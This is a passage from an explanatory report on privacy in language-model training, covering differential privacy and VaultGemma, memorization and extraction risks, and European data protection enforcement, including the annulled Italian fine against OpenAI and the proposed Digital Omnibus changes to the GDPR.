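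Large batches use up computing power that could otherwise go into a larger model. Training takes roughly 6 × M × B × S × T operations, where M is the number of parameters, B the batch size, S the length of a sequence and T the number of updates. With a fixed amount of computation, raising B means lowering M, S or T. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, plus a baseline without noise, to find the best balance. The best model size under DP was typically at least ten times smaller than without it. Extra computing power sometimes brought almost no improvement without more data or a higher ε. A revised version of these laws predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%, but nobody has tested the laws at the size of a frontier model.

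### People who appear in more than one sequence

With ε = 2, training on one sequence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, ignoring δ. Suppose a model trained without the sequence had a one-in-a-million chance of producing someone's phone number. Training on the sequence could raise that to about 7.4 in a million, which is still negligible.

The guarantee covers sequences, however, and a person may appear in many. For k sequences the factor is e^(2k):

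| Sequences about one person | Maximum factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 403 |
| 7 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 485 million |

At ten sequences the guarantee gives no protection, because it would allow the phone number's one-in-a-million probability to rise to certainty. The allowance δ also grows, to about 0.8%. Even someone who isn't well known can have their information in several sequences. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Most of the source collections contributed a document fewer than three times, but in the worst case the factor of 1.2 million applies to a single web page. However, a phone number that occurs many times within one 1,024-token sequence still counts only once.

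Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that many training sequences contain. They say that where it is clear which data belongs to which user, it would be better to protect each user's data as one unit. Web text rarely allows this, because information about a person also appears on other people's pages. The formal guarantee is therefore weakest for the details that the extraction experiments recovered most often, such as an address repeated in dozens of emails.

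Actual leakage can be far below this upper bound. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models with DP at ε = 8 and planted some records 64 times. For 64 copies, the bound grows to e^512, which is too large to guarantee anything useful, yet the models still resisted memorizing the drug names. DP noise seems to protect repeated details better than the formal guarantee implies, although nobody has shown this for contact details in VaultGemma.

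### More invented facts

The noise that differential privacy adds during training hides other rare facts as well as phone numbers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though all these Wikipedia articles postdate its release. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, GPT-2 27.7% and Gemma 3 1B 51.9%.

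VaultGemma was the only model in the comparison pre-trained with DP, so these scores do not isolate the effect of DP. The team's fine-tuning experiment isolates it better because it used the same base model, GPT-J, and the same articles each time. On AI topics, the share of supported claims fell from 37.7% without DP to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The team found that DP spreads probability over more possible next words, which may explain why the models invent an answer instead of leaving it out.

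No larger language model pre-trained with DP appears to have followed VaultGemma by December 2026. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a Google conference talk given in June, still presented VaultGemma as the proof that DP works at production scale, then turned to fine-tuning on companies' own data. Fine-tuning with DP takes much less compute than pre-training with it, but does not protect people whose details are in the pre-training corpus. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling models "privacy-preserving" when only the fine-tuning used DP, since the pre-training data gets "absolutely no privacy".

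### Fixes after training and what developers disclose

Developers can also add safeguards after training a model. Unlearning makes a model behave as if it had not seen certain data, usually through further training that makes it less likely to produce the target text. The developer must first know what to remove, and the model can start producing the text again after more training on related material. Output filters check each answer and block personal details or copied passages, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter. Zhao and colleagues also note that information may remain recoverable even when a system prevents exact copying. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for private information, but the ChatGPT attack showed that an unusual prompt can get around a model's trained behaviour. Since that attack, heise online's *Autocomplete* has reported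 that Stanford researchers could extract large parts of a Harry Potter novel from well-secured commercial models.

The companies behind the most capable models disclose little about how they handle personal data in training. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a public report on a model's training and testing, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card's description of data cleaning includes "deduplication and classification", but not whether the classifiers look for personal details or how many they miss. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the two models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

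OpenAI's card for Privacy Filter lists preparing training corpora as an intended use and reports the tool's error rates in detail. The card does not show whether OpenAI used the tool to clean the training data of its own flagship models, or how much personal data those models memorized. Google's memorization results for the Gemma family are more informative, but they cover small open models and general text, so they do not give a leakage rate for personal details in Google's larger commercial Gemini models.

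## The OpenAI fine and European data protection law

Developers volunteer little about the personal data they train on, but European regulators can order them to explain. The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data and lets national authorities investigate companies, restrict what they do and fine them. Italy's authority, the Garante, used these powers against ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the chatbot's launch.

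### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. According to PPC Land, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data ten days later. It cited the breach and wider concerns about OpenAI's legal ground for using personal data, its transparency and its lack of age checks. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. In April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age-verification system, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

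The investigation continued, and the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It decided on the fine in November 2024 and announced it on December 20, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The Garante found five violations: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without identifying a legal ground, had informed people inadequately, had no system for checking ages, had not reported the March breach to the Garante, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. The decision also required OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

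Only the first violation directly concerns whether a company may train on personal data. There, the Garante faulted OpenAI for not having identified a legal ground, which does not settle whether OpenAI could have found one.

OpenAI appealed. On March 21, 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision.

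### Why the court annulled the fine

The court based its decision on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company that operates across borders answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A company with no establishment there can face every national authority at once.

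OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on February 15, 2024. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had opened formal proceedings three weeks before that recognition and issued its decision more than eight months after it.

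The Garante argued that the one-stop-shop rule covered only continuing infringements, and that OpenAI's were complete before the Irish subsidiary existed. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company's main establishment changes before a final decision. The court added that the Garante's approach would force judges to examine an alleged infringement in detail just to find out who could investigate it. It also noted that other authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

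*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period around ChatGPT's launch. The Board's own work also gives some support to the Garante's distinction. Cross-Border Data Forum pointed out that the Board, in a footnote in its 2024 report on ChatGPT, called for transferring cases about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature".

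The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains. It therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, and the annulment does not make that training lawful. That question now falls to the Irish DPC, at least in principle. When the court ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and the Garante was waiting for the court's reasoning, published on May 28, before considering an appeal. On the Garante's website, a notice now replaces Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) and describes the decision as "temporarily removed".

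The distinction between finished and continuing infringements is hard to apply to training. A failure to report a breach is arguably over once the deadline has passed. But if a trained model still contains personal data, the company continues to process that data as long as it keeps the model.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that a trained model consists only of numbers that express how tokens relate to one another. A name such as "Marta Lindqvist" is split into several fragments, none of which identifies anyone, and the model holds no record linking them to a person. If the model outputs a real detail, the authority said, the match may be a coincidence. It also considered the known extraction attacks too laborious to count as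 means "reasonably likely" to be used, the GDPR's test for whether a person is identifiable. It accepted that the GDPR applies to the training itself and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) reply that the form of storage is irrelevant, because the GDPR's definition of personal data requires no particular format. If someone can extract a memorized detail from a model, the model contains that detail, even if nobody can identify the parameters that hold it.

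Nolte and colleagues are right that information stored as numbers can still be personal data. An ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which identifies anyone, yet a file of names and addresses clearly contains personal data. Hamburg's point about likelihood is stronger, because an output shows that a model holds a detail only if the model wasn't guessing, as Luo and colleagues' models often were. But guessing does not easily explain the phone numbers GPT-J produced, and the ChatGPT attack cost little. At least some models have held details that an outsider could retrieve without great effort.

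The EDPB made the answer depend on the model. In Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, it treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

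The assessment covers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to show this with evidence such as records of how it chose and filtered the training data and the results of extraction tests. GPT-J would probably not qualify as anonymous. VaultGemma has a better claim, at least for long passages. Outsiders lack the figures to judge the largest commercial models.

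The answer determines how far people's rights extend:

| Request | If the model contains personal data | If the model is anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Covers the model as well as datasets, prompts and outputs | Covers only datasets, prompts and outputs |
| Correction | May require changing what the model has learned | Applies to stored records and outputs |
| Erasure | May require unlearning or retraining | Stops at datasets, logs and stored outputs |

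Anyone who downloads and stores a model that contains personal data is processing that data, so they need a legal ground. Under Opinion 28/2024, a developer's unlawful training can also affect the legality of later use if personal data remains in the model, but not if the model is anonymous.

These rights are hard to use even where they apply, because a company cannot look someone up in a model's parameters. The GDPR does not require a company to identify people solely to answer such requests, unless they supply information that makes identification possible. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the Board adopted in July, acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

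Correction depends less on the dispute, because someone could demand a correction to a model's output even if Hamburg is right about the model itself. A false birth date relates to a real person whether the model memorized it or made it up, and the draft guidelines apply the duty of accuracy to any personal data that a model outputs. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements.

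### The legitimate-interest test

Collecting personal data to train a model needs a legal ground, whatever the finished model contains. Consent is rarely practical, since a company that scrapes the web has no contact with most of the people on it. The Board does not consider posting something publicly, or a website's failure to block crawlers, to be consent.

Most private developers therefore rely on legitimate interest. This ground has three conditions, all of which a developer must meet:

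1. **The interest is legitimate.** It must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. **The processing is necessary.** There must be no equally effective way that intrudes less. A developer who crawls a large part of the web may fail here if narrower criteria or synthetic data would do.
3. **The person's interests do not override it.** This is the balancing test. It considers how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, whether they include children, and what those people could reasonably expect.

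Users' expectations depend partly on the website. In one of the Board's examples, a person posts on an open platform that warns users about scraping, and can reasonably expect developers to use the post. In another, the platform forbids AI training and blocks crawlers, so its users cannot reasonably expect developers to use their posts.

If the balancing test goes against developers, they can add safeguards and repeat it. In the Board's example of a text model that would generally pass, the developer uses only freely accessible pages that people have manifestly made public, excludes copyrighted works whose owners object, limits memorization, restricts harmful outputs, names its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. A company that collects voice recordings for a voice generator without any such measures would fail.

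The draft guidelines also set out what developers should do at each stage. Before collection, they should:

- consider synthetic data and define precisely what they need;
- map the personal data that their sources contain;
- filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions and locations;
- exclude sites that typically hold sensitive material, such as social networks used mainly by minors;
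- leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

During and after collection, they should remove details with a recognisable format, such as phone and Social Security numbers. Where feasible, they should also anonymise or pseudonymise real data, or replace it with synthetic data. Pseudonymising means replacing identifiers such as names with codes, so that linking the data to a person requires additional information. Other safeguards include deduplication and an opt-out list that people can join before a crawl.

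Some of this matches the problems that auditors found. The Board suggests excluding online directories where anyone can look up a person's address, and such rules could have kept some of the voter lists and phone dumps out of C4. But they would not exclude the many ordinary pages that hold only a few personal details, and filters for fixed formats miss names. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) observes that the draft is unusually candid in acknowledging that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it.

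Sensitive data raises a harder problem, because the GDPR generally prohibits processing information about health, ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation, and a large crawl will pick some up anyway. The Board draws on a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that collects such data incidentally might rely on the same reasoning if it tries to keep the data out, deletes what it finds, tests whether the data can be extracted from the model and filters the outputs. The Board wants this assessed case by case. Its position could still change, since it took comments on the draft until October 30, 2026.

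### Ireland's approach

Much of the enforcement depends on Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often negotiates with companies before they launch a product. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical safeguards such as output filtering. In August 2024 the DPC went to court over X's use of public posts to train the Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently.

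The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, reviews this supervision from 2021 to 2025. It describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the regulator influence a product's design before any processing begins. It also reports a significant increase in AI cases, partly because of generative AI. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan said in May that AI accounted for 25% of the regulator's engagement with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share.

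On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced another result of such talks in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could access through users' email and messaging accounts, but have now committed not to. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because it would also expose people who wrote to the user and knew nothing about the agent. Several companies also promised not to train on health data and other specially protected categories. The DPC reminded people that they can opt out of model training.

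These commitments may prevent more harm than a late fine would, because they come before the data enters a model. But the statement does not name the companies, and a private commitment sets no precedent for others. The statement also concerns private messages, so it does not settle what developers may do with public web pages, which the Rome court also left open.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

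EU lawmakers may answer part of that question themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position on October 21, 2026.

The Council's text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the balancing test would remain because it is part of that ground. A training set could contain specially protected data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

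This reversed an April Council draft, which had explicitly rejected the Commission's version of the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the new text "digital expropriation". The group argues that it would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old posts by people who have never been customers of an AI company. That overstates the change if the balancing test remains. noyb has a better point about the safeguards, since the Council's text mainly refers to duties that apply anyway. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, whereas the existing right that the Council cites allows people to opt out only in specific cases.

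*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports the article. It argues that confirming that training does not always need consent would remove legal doubts that have held back European AI development. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* adds that European businesses face a regulatory risk that foreign competitors do not. This is only partly true, because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies, such as OpenAI, that offer services to people in the EU.

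Both sides probably exaggerate the effect. The Board and several national authorities already accept that legitimate interest can cover AI training. The article would make it harder to challenge that principle in court, but a developer would still have to show that its own use of the data was necessary and proportionate.

The Council also refused to change the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not necessarily be personal for every organisation just because someone could use it to identify a person. The EU's data protection supervisor warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council did add an article under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. This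 keeps part of the Commission's idea and could benefit a developer who buys a pseudonymised dataset. Whether a trained model contains personal data would still depend on the test in Opinion 28/2024.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political camps were still far apart in early October, Stroebele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a common text, with the Commission taking part, and both must formally adopt it before it becomes law.
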